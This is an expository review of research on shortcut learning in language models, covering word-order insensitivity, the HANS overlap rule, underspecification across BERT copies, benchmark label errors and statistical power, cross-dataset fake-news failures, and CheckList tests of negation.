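Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, tested BERT, RoBERTa and a related model, ALBERT, on six GLUE tasks with two possible answers. They shuffled one sentence per example, used only examples that the model had first answered correctly, and balanced the two answers so that guessing would give 50%. They measured sensitivity to word order as

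s = (100 − p) / (100 − 50)

where p is the percentage still correct after shuffling. A model that ignores order completely has s = 0, and one whose accuracy falls to chance has s = 1.

On five of the tasks, the models kept between 75.7% and 89.4% of their correct answers after the words were scrambled (p), so s was between 0.49 and 0.21. On QQP, p was 83.2%. Half of those examples were non-duplicates, and "not a duplicate" is a reasonable answer for a scrambled question too. Even if the models got all of those right, they must still have classified about two thirds of the scrambled duplicates as duplicates. Swapping two nouns had even less effect. The models kept 86.9% of their correct answers on QQP, even though such a swap can turn "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?"

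Pham and colleagues also looked inside RoBERTa for the cause. Of its 144 attention heads, components that determine how much each word's representation draws on every other word, they identified 15 that link similar words in a question and a possible answer, wherever those words appear. They then tested RoBERTa with these heads switched off on QNLI, the GLUE task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. Accuracy on examples it had previously got right fell to 75.5%, compared with 97.0% when they switched off 15 random heads. RoBERTa therefore relies partly on word matching to do this task.

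In *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021), Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues shuffled both sentences of each MNLI pair in 100 different ways, leaving no word in its original place. For 98.7% of the pairs, RoBERTa-large chose the correct label for at least one of the 100 shuffled versions. This is weak evidence that the model ignores word order, because random guessing among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts.

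The average is more informative. For pairs that RoBERTa had first labelled correctly, it gave the correct label to 70.7% of the shuffled versions. A model that ignored word order would score 100%. InferSent, an older network without BERT-style pretraining, scored 84.2%, so RoBERTa was only slightly more sensitive to word order.

### Do the tests require word order?

These results may reflect the tests as much as the models. If the answer can be worked out from the words alone, a model can ignore word order without losing accuracy. One of the scrambled hypotheses in *UnNatural Language Inference* reads "bars restaurants are There and to close boats", which a patient reader can turn back into a sentence about boats close to bars and restaurants. This doesn't work for HANS because its nouns are interchangeable, so the words "doctor", "lawyer" and "visited" don't indicate who visited whom.

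Several experiments suggest that models can do well on some standard benchmarks with little information about word order. Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MNLI using only shuffled sentences, then tested it on normal ones. It scored 84.6%, compared with 87.3% after normal training. Pham and colleagues estimate that the most important word in a sentence is enough to predict at least 60% of the labels in SST-2, a dataset of film reviews.

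Pham and colleagues also made RoBERTa more sensitive to word order by first training it to tell real sentences from copies with two words swapped. Its sensitivity scores rose by a factor of about 1.5 to 2, but its average accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points on four of the five tasks they retested and rose by one point on the fifth, a small NLI dataset, RTE. If those tests had depended heavily on word order, the extra sensitivity should have helped more.

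People do poorly on scrambled pairs. In a study by Gupta and colleagues, online workers correctly labelled only 35% of the nonsense NLI pairs, compared with 77% of the originals. Some of the nonsense pairs had words deleted or replaced, so shuffling does not account for the whole drop. Sinha and colleagues used only shuffled pairs, and two NLI experts scored 58% and 38% on them. The researchers had chosen only pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so the experts' scores cannot be fairly compared with the model's.

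So the models probably do not reach the right labels just by reconstructing the sentences. Shuffling preserves shared words and the clues that annotators leave in the data, such as the word "nobody" in a hypothesis. Both the reply and the criticism are therefore partly right, because the tests do not require word order and the models use information that people would not rely on.

### Grammar that pretraining teaches and MNLI does not use

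BERT-type models can represent at least some grammar. In CoLA, one of Pham and colleagues' six tasks, models judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. Shuffling the words lowered accuracy to 50.7% because the models classified nearly every scrambled sentence as unacceptable. The same pretrained networks ignored word order when they were fine-tuned on QQP.

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) tested how much benchmark scores depend on word order learned in pretraining. They pretrained one copy of RoBERTa on normal books and Wikipedia articles, and another on the same text with the words of every sentence shuffled. Then they fine-tuned both on normal examples. The copy pretrained on shuffled text scored 82.6% on MNLI, only 3.4 points below the other.

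A grammar test without fine-tuning gave a very different result. The researchers hid the verb in sentences from Wikipedia and compared the probabilities each copy of the model gave to the singular and plural forms. Another noun stood between subject and verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", so the form that agreed with the nearest noun could be wrong. The normally pretrained copy preferred the correct form in 91.2% of cases and the other copy in 59.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. RoBERTa had learned a good deal about grammar from normal pretraining, but this knowledge added little to its MNLI score.

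McCoy and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about BERT. The version they used scored 0% on HANS pairs that swap subject and object, although earlier work had found that it did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling the two apart. They think BERT had this information but could not learn from MNLI how it bears on entailment. Consistent with this, BERT did very well on HANS once they added similar pairs to its training data. SPINN, one of the older networks, received a grammatical analysis of each sentence as part of its input but still scored only between 2% and 11% on the non-entailed pairs.

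### Larger and later models

Models that work from a prompt skip the fine-tuning on MNLI, but they did not do well on HANS without solved examples. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion parameters scored 51.6% on HANS with no solved examples in the prompt, then 60.0% and 73.2% as the number of examples rose. The much smaller GPT-2 stayed near 50% regardless of the number of examples.

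An overall score near 50% can come from guessing or from a consistent shortcut, so separate scores for the non-entailed pairs are more useful. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, give these for several models from 2023:

| Model and prompt | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 100% | 73.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, no examples, step-by-step reasoning | 100% | 61.3% | 94.0% |
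| Gemini-Pro, no examples | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B, no examples | 40.7% | 53.8% | 34.9% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B, three examples | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

GPT-4 had clearly overcome the broadest rule, and it got at least 94% of the entailed pairs right with either of these prompts. It had more trouble with the subsequence rule, and reasoning step by step lowered its score there. Gemini-Pro made this kind of mistake even when it wrote out its reasoning. Given the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", it concluded that the professor had recommended the banker, on the grounds that the two statements had the same syntax.

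Some of these sentences also mislead people. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" afterwards answered that Jerry had played the violin. GPT-4's three scores without examples average 84.5%, above the 77% that the online workers reached on non-entailed pairs.

When given three examples, LLaMA2-Chat-70B labelled nearly every HANS pair as entailed, a result similar to BERT's in 2019. It still scored 57.8% on a balanced set of MNLI pairs, so it was not giving the same answer every time. The smaller ChatGLM3-6B, given the same sort of prompt, scored 0% on all three kinds of non-entailed HANS pair but only 35.6% on MNLI. It probably answered "entailment" to almost everything because it could not do the task, so its HANS result is not evidence that it judged by shared words.

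In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that solved examples help. They tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models before any training to follow instructions. The models did poorly on HANS without examples and much better with even one, and larger models did better still. The source of the examples may explain why the two studies disagree. Yuan and colleagues took theirs from MNLI, where matching words usually do mean entailment. Madaan and colleagues appear to have taken theirs from HANS itself, from which the model could learn that this rule fails. The improvement is unlikely to come from memorised answers, because Madaan and colleagues found little or no HANS text in the training data of two models they trained themselves.

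The leading models of 2026 are much stronger than any of these, so GPT-4's errors are a poor guide to their performance. Newer models can also have a different problem with word order, in which the arrangement of the words itself misleads them. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) examines false associations that language models learn between sentence structures and subject areas.

The original failure is still easy to reproduce in small models. In *UNMASK* (2026), the smaller version of BERT with ordinary fine-tuning scored 84.6% on MNLI but averaged 9.5% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, with a large spread between runs. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) tested Gemma 3 1B, a 2025 model with about a billion parameters, which scored 52.3% on HANS overall. The paper had identified attention heads in the model that help connect a displaced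 phrase (such as "who" in "the athlete who the judges saw") to its place in the sentence. Strengthening the output of those heads by 50% raised the score only to 54.9%.

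## Why held-out test sets do not register shortcuts

In 2019, the smaller version of BERT scored 84% on MNLI and 0% on HANS pairs that swap subject and object. MNLI contains very few pairs of that kind, so a model can fail all of them with almost no effect on its MNLI score.

### The arithmetic of rare counterexamples

Suppose that a shortcut gives the wrong answer on a share c of the test examples. If a model's accuracy is B on those examples and A on all the others, its overall accuracy is

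accuracy = (1 − c) × A + c × B

A model that relies on the shortcut and gets every counterexample wrong (B = 0) scores (1 − c) × A. If it got every counterexample right (B = 1) and kept the same accuracy A elsewhere, it would score c higher. Failing every counterexample therefore lowers the score by at most c, however serious the weakness is.

MNLI's training data give an estimate of c for the overlap rule. The rule is right on 89% of the training pairs it covers, with 2,158 supporting it and 261 contradicting it. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) reports 392,702 training pairs in total. At the same rate of counterexamples, the 9,815 development pairs from the familiar genres should include six or seven, which are worth 0.07 points of accuracy. On a fresh set of the same size from the same source, the score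 of a model like BERT would typically shift by √(0.84 × 0.16 / 9,815), or about 0.4 points, by chance alone.

A larger test set from the same source would not help much. Ten times as many pairs would include about 65 counterexamples and reduce the sampling error to 0.12 points, but failing all 65 would still lower the score by only 0.07 points.

Even six or seven may overstate how many test examples count against the shortcut, because a model can get some of the counterexamples right by using other shortcuts. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* reports that in 133 of the 261 training counterexamples, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right with a second crude rule that labels such pairs as contradictions. That leaves 128 training pairs, which is equivalent to about three in a test set of MNLI's size.

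The strict overlap rule covers only 0.6% of MNLI's training pairs, so it cannot explain much of BERT's 84% accuracy. BERT probably learned something looser, in which shared words count as evidence for entailment. The MNLI score is a poor measure of how a model handles pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise.

### One hundred copies of BERT

If the score barely depends on these pairs, models with the same score should be able to differ on them. Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen tested this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* by fine-tuning 100 copies of the smaller BERT on MNLI. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

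| Test | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0.0% | 19% | 66.2% |
| HANS, "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" → "The doctors saw the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| HANS, conjunctions | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| HANS, passives | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The HANS rows cover only pairs where the premise does not entail the hypothesis, and guessing would get 50% of them right. On pairs that swap the subject and object, one copy was always wrong and another did somewhat better than guessing, but their MNLI scores did not distinguish them. An earlier BERT scored 0% on these pairs partly through bad luck, but luck does not explain its failure on passives, since none of the 100 copies got more than 4% of those right.

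Choosing the copy with the highest MNLI score would probably not have found a better one. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times with different random seeds and split the test images into two halves. The quarter of the networks that scored best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Their lead on the first half was almost all luck with particular images. Jordan also found little real difference between fine-tuning runs of the smaller BERT. Real differences between runs appeared when the test data came from a different source than the training data.

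The copies of BERT also differ internally. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) took the ten best and the ten worst copies on HANS's overlap pairs and built hybrids that joined the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another. On ordinary MNLI pairs, hybrids of two good copies or two bad ones lost almost no accuracy, but hybrids of a good and a bad copy lost a lot if the switch came in the last quarter of the network. The two groups had evidently learned different things in their final layers, although each copy on its own scored about the same on these pairs.

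### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. The procedure does not select among these models, so details such as the random seed determine which one it produces.

Underspecification differs from a simpler kind of failure, in which the shortcut raises the held-out score. For example, one network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The marks carry information about the doctor's judgement, so any procedure that aims for the highest held-out score will favour a network that uses them, and every training run should show the same defect. With underspecification, a model without the defect may score just as well, but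 nothing in the procedure makes it the likely result. BERT's results on passives look like the simpler kind of failure, and its results on swapped nouns look like underspecification.

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment with the larger version and also varied the pretraining. They pretrained five copies from different seeds and fine-tuned each one 20 times on MNLI. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the familiar genres. The rank correlation between MNLI accuracy and HANS accuracy was 0.07, where 1 means that both tests rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. MNLI accuracy correlated more strongly, at about 0.4, with performance on text containing spelling errors. Results on different challenge sets were mostly unrelated, so a model that did well on one was not generally more robust.

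The 100 models scored within one point of each other on MNLI, and much of that difference was probably noise of the kind Jordan describes, so no test could have correlated strongly with their MNLI scores. The correlation of 0.07 therefore means that held-out accuracy cannot be used to choose between models with nearly equal scores, but it doesn't show how well accuracy predicts robustness among models whose scores are far apart.

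### Competency problems

The overlap rule fails on pairs that MNLI lacks. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that a test set can also mislead because of what it contains. It defines a competency problem as a task in which no single simple feature, such as the presence of one word, carries any information about the label. With two equally common labels, p(label | word) would be 0.5 for every word. The paper argues that language understanding should be treated as such a task because the meaning of a sentence depends on how its words combine. For example, "amazing" can occur in praise, in sarcasm or after "not".

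Real datasets depart from this standard, and Gardner and colleagues model how. A writer draws an example from an unbiased pool. If it contains "amazing" and is negative, the writer rejects it with probability r and draws again. For every positive example with "amazing" that gets into the dataset, 1 − r negative ones do, so

p(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0 this is 0.5, and with r = 0.5 it is two thirds. The formula does not depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more examples in the same way does not reduce the bias. A random split gives the training and test sets the same bias. With r = 0.5, the rule "amazing means positive" is right on about two thirds of the examples that contain the word in both sets, but it would be right on only half of such examples in the unbiased pool.

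To find such words, Gardner and colleagues use a standard statistical test:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias, which is one third for SNLI's three labels. They tested about 28,000 words, so they set a strict threshold to avoid chance findings, which works out to a z of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times counts as an artifact only if at least 57% of its occurrences have the same label. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, 36% is enough.

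Unlike pointwise mutual information, this test also picks out very common words that are only weakly associated with a label. "For" and "to" had the highest z for the neutral label, and "there" had the highest z for entailment.

Models pick up these slight leanings. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a version of ALBERT fine-tuned on SNLI, leaving the other sentence empty. The model's probability for entailment averaged 14.7 points higher with the 50 words that had the highest z for that label than with the 50 that had the lowest. The difference was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, and the model may give these words less weight in full sentences.

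One objection to their standard is that "amazing" really is more common in favourable reviews, and people who skim reviews use that fact. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system for sorting reviews should use it too. They object only to treating the system's score as a measure of how well it understands language. The disagreement is therefore more about the purpose of a test than about the facts, and most GLUE datasets served both to test performance on a task and to measure language understanding.

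### Averages, wrong labels and small tests

Several other features of the standard tests made failures harder to notice.

An average can hide a weakness even when it affects a whole task. WNLI, one of GLUE's nine tasks, depends on working out what a pronoun refers to and was designed to exclude simple statistical cues. Nangia and Bowman report that BERT scored 65.1% on it, no better than always giving the most common answer, while people scored 95.9%. BERT's average over GLUE was still only 6.6 points below the human average. The low WNLI score may reflect the task's small training set of 634 pairs as well as the lack of cues. Reporting accuracy separately for each group of examples avoids this problem only for groups that somebody has thought to define. For example, nobody reported scores for non-entailed pairs with matching words until they suspected the overlap rule.

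Wrong and doubtful labels hide a model's failures when scores are near the top of the scale. Williams and colleagues report that all five annotators agreed on only 58.2% of MNLI's development and test pairs. All 100 copies of BERT got the same 526 of the 9,815 development pairs wrong. Some of those pairs look mislabelled. One hypothesis adds the words "said the report" to a premise that mentions no report, and the official label is entailment. On other pairs, BERT is mistaken. In one premise, a man leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle, and the hypothesis swaps the two horses. HANS exposes this same weakness, but in MNLI the pair is one item in a list of errors that also contains bad labels, and it lowers the score by only 0.01 percentage points.

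The same confusion affected much later models. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked samples from 15 tests that researchers had largely stopped using because the best models scored so highly. They gave the questions to several leading models and read every question that any model got wrong. Up to about 30% of the questions in the reading-comprehension sets, including SQuAD 2.0, had problems. A worker had made one answerable question unanswerable by changing "is" to "isn't", which produced "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

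On most of the 15 tests, bad questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent errors, but the models still made some real errors on the remaining questions. Most of the models tested, the leading ones of January 2025, misread a sentence about someone who stirs coffee with a pen until "it got full of ink", where "it" is the coffee. When asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first one more than 85% of the time. Researchers had blamed bad labels for the last few percent of errors and moved on to harder tests, so developers had little reason to look for patterns like these.

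A low human score can make a task look solved. On CoLA, GLUE's test of grammatical acceptability, the best model of May 2019 scored 65.4. That was one point below the 66.4 scored by Nangia and Bowman's briefly trained workers, but about six points below the 71.3 that linguistics doctoral students had scored in an earlier study.

Finally, many test sets are too small to detect the improvements that researchers look for. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists, and researchers usually want at least 80%. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated the smallest improvement over the best models of May 2020 that each GLUE test could detect with that power:

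| Test set | Examples | Smallest detectable gain | Average gain claimed in papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1,725 | 1.62 points | 0.63 points |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 1,821 | 1.02 points | 0.57 points |
| MNLI, familiar genres | 9,796 | 0.67 points | 0.97 points |

On the three smallest test sets, the typical claimed gain is well below what the test can reliably detect. MNLI is large enough for ordinary comparisons, but the smallest gain it can reliably detect is 0.67 points, about ten times the 0.07 points a model would gain if it stopped using the overlap rule entirely.

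The usual significance test for two models, McNemar's, helps to explain why. It uses only the examples that one model gets right and the other wrong:

χ² = (n₁ − n₂)² / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ counts the examples that only the first model gets right, n₂ counts those that only the second gets right, and χ² must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Any two of the 100 BERT copies gave different labels to about 7% of the development pairs, or some 680. Suppose that one copy gets the six or seven overlap counterexamples right, the other gets them wrong, and the two are equally accurate on the rest. Even if exactly one copy is right in only half of the 680 disagreements, χ² is about 0.1, because random disagreements on other pairs far outnumber the six or seven improvements.

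### Fake news and sarcasm in 2026

The most direct remedy is to test a model on data that someone else collected in another way. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) did this for fake-news and sarcasm detection with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa. He fine-tuned the model on one dataset, then scored it on a held-out fifth of that dataset and, without further training, on a second dataset for the same task. He also ran each comparison with the two datasets swapped.

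In Urdu, the model trained on the Ax-to-Grind dataset scored 92.9% on held-out articles from that dataset. On a second dataset, Notri-Fact, it scored 50.1% and classified 13,350 of the 13,388 articles as fake, although only half were. A model trained on Notri-Fact scored 95.3% on held-out articles from Notri-Fact and 77.3% on Ax-to-Grind.

Haroon blames article length. Fake articles in Ax-to-Grind average 117 words and real ones 35, so a model can learn that long articles are fake. Articles of both kinds in Notri-Fact average 160 to 170 words, so a model using that rule would label nearly all of them fake. This fits the lopsided answers, but one of his experiments weakens the explanation. When he cut every Ax-to-Grind article to 50 words before training, held-out accuracy fell only to 92.2%. Some of the length difference remained, because many real articles are shorter than 50 words, but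 the model must also have had other clues. Testing the model trained on shortened articles on Notri-Fact would have been more informative, but none of his 13 experiments did that.

The English ISOT dataset takes all its real news from Reuters and its fake news from sites that fact-checkers had flagged. XLM-RoBERTa scored 100% on held-out ISOT articles, as did two simple classifiers based on word counts. On another English dataset, XLM-RoBERTa's accuracy was 50.1%. A model could score 100% on ISOT just by recognising Reuters' style, which would be of little use on the other dataset.

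The sarcasm result was milder. A model trained on posts from debate forums scored 78.7% on held-out posts and 64.0% on tweets, but a model trained on tweets scored 68.5% on tweets. So most of the 14.7-point drop comes from tweets being harder, rather than from a shortcut that stopped working.

The study's reported macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) of 0.005 for the Urdu failure cannot be right, because a program that always answers "fake" on balanced data would score about 0.33. The accuracy and the count of articles classified as fake agree with each other and are enough to establish the failure.

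### What held-out accuracy does predict

Held-out scores are still informative, and the models that raised them after 2018 also improved on unfamiliar data. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared BERT-type models with older networks on seven datasets, training them on one kind of text and testing them on another. A BERT model trained only on MNLI's telephone conversations scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. On a task that involves rating how similar two sentences are, an older network's score fell by more than 35% when the source of the sentences changed, while RoBERTa's rose slightly.

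Hendrycks and colleagues reject the explanation that pretrained models are robust simply because they are more accurate. On film reviews, models with similar held-out accuracy had very different accuracy on reviews from another source, and larger versions of BERT and ALBERT lost no less accuracy than smaller ones. But a drop of constant size is compatible with more accurate models usually doing better on new data, because if two models both lose five points, the more accurate one is still more accurate.

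Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data rose together across many image classifiers, almost regardless of a model's design or the size of its training set. Exceptions included some artificially altered images and a set of tissue samples. Their evidence comes from images, so it supports the same expectation for language only by analogy.

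The accuracy formula shows how these findings fit with the failures on HANS. If a shortcut fails on a share c of the original data and c′ of the new data, and A and B stay the same, accuracy falls by (c′ − c) × (A − B). Moving from telephone conversations to letters changes the premises' topics and style, but one group of workers wrote the hypotheses for all of MNLI's genres from nearly the same instructions. The clues they left should be about equally reliable across genres, so c′ is close to c and accuracy hardly changes. HANS raises the share of counterexamples to one half, and BERT's accuracy there is about 55%.

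## Tests of one skill at a time: negation, names, time and roles

HANS exposed the overlap rule because its makers already suspected that models used it and wrote templates to test for it. A tester can do the same for any skill by writing many short examples that depend on it and scoring them separately. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues turned this into a general procedure in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). CheckList, their method and software, needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial systems whose code and training data are secret.

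### How CheckList builds a test

The tester first makes a grid, with skills as rows and three types of test as columns. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest starting with ten skills: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, tolerance of typos, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, pronouns, who did what to whom, and logical consistency.

A **minimum functionality test** is a set of simple examples with known answers, like the small checks programmers write for each part of a program. An **invariance test** makes a change that should not affect the answer. For example, replacing "San Jose" with "Denver" in a tweet to an airline should not change the predicted sentiment. A **directional expectation test** makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make the predicted sentiment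 more positive. Invariance and directional tests compare two answers from the same model, so they can use real, unlabelled tweets.

The tester then fills the cells of the grid, usually with templates. This one is a minimum functionality test of negation:

I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}.

Suppose the tester lists two negations ("didn't", "can't say I"), two verbs ("love", "like") and three things ("food", "flight", "service"). The software produces all 12 combinations, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the service", and the right label for each is negative. To find more verbs, the tester can leave a gap in "I really … the flight". RoBERTa fills the gap with "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and the tester sorts these into positive and negative lists.

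The result is a failure rate, the share of cases the model gets wrong. A model that labels 3 of the 12 sentences as positive has a failure rate of 25%. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 76.4% of the cases in a negation test built from this template. That figure applies only to sentences of this pattern, not to all negated sentences. In invariance tests, a case counts as a failure only if the label changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1.

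### BERT and RoBERTa under CheckList

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa. On standard benchmarks, BERT had an accuracy of 92.7% on SST-2 (film reviews) and 91.1% on QQP (duplicate questions), while RoBERTa had 94.8% and 91.3%.

| Task and example | Right answer | BERT fails | RoBERTa fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | positive or neutral | 84.8% | 7.2% |
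| Sentiment: "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | negative | 74.0% | 30.2% |
| Sentiment: "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | depends on the question | 55.4% | 54.8% |
| Sentiment: "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | the present view | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| Duplicates: eating "after 10pm" / "before 10pm" | not duplicates | 98.0% | 34.4% |
| Duplicates: "he would reject her" / "she would reject him" | not duplicates | 79.0% | 96.6% |
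| Duplicates: one name changed, such as Donald Trump to John Green | not duplicates | 35.1% | 30.1% |
| Duplicates: "a person who is not biased" / "a biased person" | not duplicates | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| Duplicates: "a positive person" / "a person who is not negative" | duplicates | 81.6% | 88.6% |

About 18% of the development sentences in SST-2 contain negation, and BERT classified 91.5% of those correctly and RoBERTa 93.9%. So even a separate score for negated sentences would not have revealed the problem. The models could probably classify these film reviews from other clues, whereas the sentiment of "awful, but it wasn't" depends entirely on the last word.

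Some of the failure rates in the grid are weak evidence of how well these two models understand language. BERT failed on 94.6% of neutral sentences such as "That is a private aircraft", and RoBERTa on 81.8%. But SST-2 has only positive and negative labels, so neither model had been trained on a neutral example. Ribeiro and colleagues counted an answer as neutral when the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds, and training on two labels does little to teach a model to give such a probability.

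The same objection does not apply to BERT's 84.8% failure rate, because that test accepts both "positive" and "neutral", and BERT failed only when it gave "positive" a probability below one third. In sentences like "I am a black woman", BERT always answered "negative" when the adjective was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and "positive" when it was "Asian" or "straight". The missing label does not justify this difference either.

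A low failure rate can also mislead, because all the cases in a test may have the same right answer. RoBERTa always distinguished "a person who is not biased" from "a biased person", but it also treated "a positive person" and "a person who is not negative" as different in 88.6% of cases. It may have learned that two questions are not duplicates if only one of them contains "not". That rule would pass the first test without accounting for how "not" changes the meaning of a sentence.

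The results on roles are harder to explain. RoBERTa labelled pairs like "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" as duplicates every time, and pairs like "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" as non-duplicates 98.6% of the time. Both labels are wrong, and a model that checked only whether the names came in the same order would make both mistakes. But RoBERTa also labelled pairs like "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" as duplicates every time, even though the names are in a different order.

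The larger BERT had an F1 of 93.2 on SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark. But given "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor." and the question "Who is not an actor?", it answered "Mark", and it failed every case of this kind. It also failed 82.9% of questions about who did something first or last. Its errors also followed stereotypes. When the passage said that a woman was a doctor and a man was not, BERT named the man as the doctor in 89.1% of cases. When the man was the doctor and the woman was not, it named the woman in only 3.2%.

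### Commercial systems

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the sentiment tests on paid services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019, and got similar results in April 2020. Microsoft's and Amazon's services failed every test of negation at the end of a sentence, and Google's failed 90.4% of them. Google's service also failed on 54.2% of sentences as simple as "The food is not poor", and changed its answer for 20.8% of tweets when only a place name changed. BERT and RoBERTa did better than the services on almost every test except those with neutral answers. This is surprising because the tests were about airlines and many used tweets, while BERT and RoBERTa had been fine-tuned on film reviews and the companies advertised their services for social media.

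The team behind Microsoft's service already tested it on public datasets and on its own collections of examples, including one for negation. Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the team, explaining the method without showing the tests they had already written. The team thought of about 30 tests, ran about 20, and found many bugs it had not known about. Some tests went beyond the original grid, including one for complaints that depend on an unstated expectation, such as "There was no AC" from a customer who expected air conditioning.

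### Negation before fine-tuning

CheckList tests models after fine-tuning, so it does not show whether a weakness comes from pretraining or from the labelled data. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, tested BERT without fine-tuning, by having it fill in a missing word as it was pretrained to do. She used material from a 1983 psychology experiment with 18 nouns. Each noun appeared in two openings, such as "A robin is a …" and "A robin is not a …", with two endings to compare, here "bird" and "tree". BERT passed if it gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one.

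Both versions of BERT passed 100% of the cases without "not" and 0% of the cases with it. For "A robin is not a …", the larger version's most probable words were "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly".

BERT may fail these tests because it learned to predict what people write, and people rarely write that a robin is not a tree. Even so, its word predictions are a poor guide to what is true. Ettinger's results partly support this explanation. The larger BERT gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one for every negated sentence that people might well say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very …", but for none of the odder ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very …". She suspects that BERT's training text contained more statements like the first kind. These supplementary tests used only 16 base sentences.

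People show a trace of the same effect. In the 1983 experiment, readers' electrical brain responses about 400 milliseconds after seeing a word suggested that they expected "bird" more than "tree", even after "not". Readers with more time can correct this first impression. Ettinger chose the material because a model that relies on quick associations should fail on it too.

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, ran a much larger test, inserting a negation into 42,867 fill-in questions about facts and comparing BERT's answers with and without it. The larger BERT model completed both "Birds can …" and "Birds cannot …" with "fly", and gave "fly" a slightly higher probability after "cannot". In the two largest groups of facts, its first choice stayed the same in 45.0% and 54.2% of cases. In the rest, the negation changed its first choice,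 sometimes correctly. For example, it completed "Lexus is owned by …" with "Toyota" and "Lexus is not owned by …" with "Ferrari".

Ettinger's 18 nouns were too few to measure how often adding "not" changes BERT's answer. In *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023) built 770 sentence pairs from templates and another 750 with GPT-3's help. Adding "not" changed the larger BERT's first choice in 33.3% of the original pairs, 53.5% of the template pairs and 40.3% of the GPT-3 pairs. These results show that BERT responds to "not" more often than Ettinger's small set suggested. They do not overturn her 0%, because this measure does not check whether the new answer is true.

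BERT's trouble with negation seems to have causes beyond the rarity of negated sentences in ordinary text, which Kassner and Schütze suspected was to blame. They trained a BERT from scratch on equal numbers of positive and negative artificial sentences, such as "x is good" and "x is not bad". It filled in about 90% of the training sentences correctly but only about 20% of unseen ones. After they fine-tuned it to label sentences as true or false, it got 100% of unseen sentences right. The network could learn what "not" does when the labels required it, much as BERT did well on HANS after training on similar pairs.

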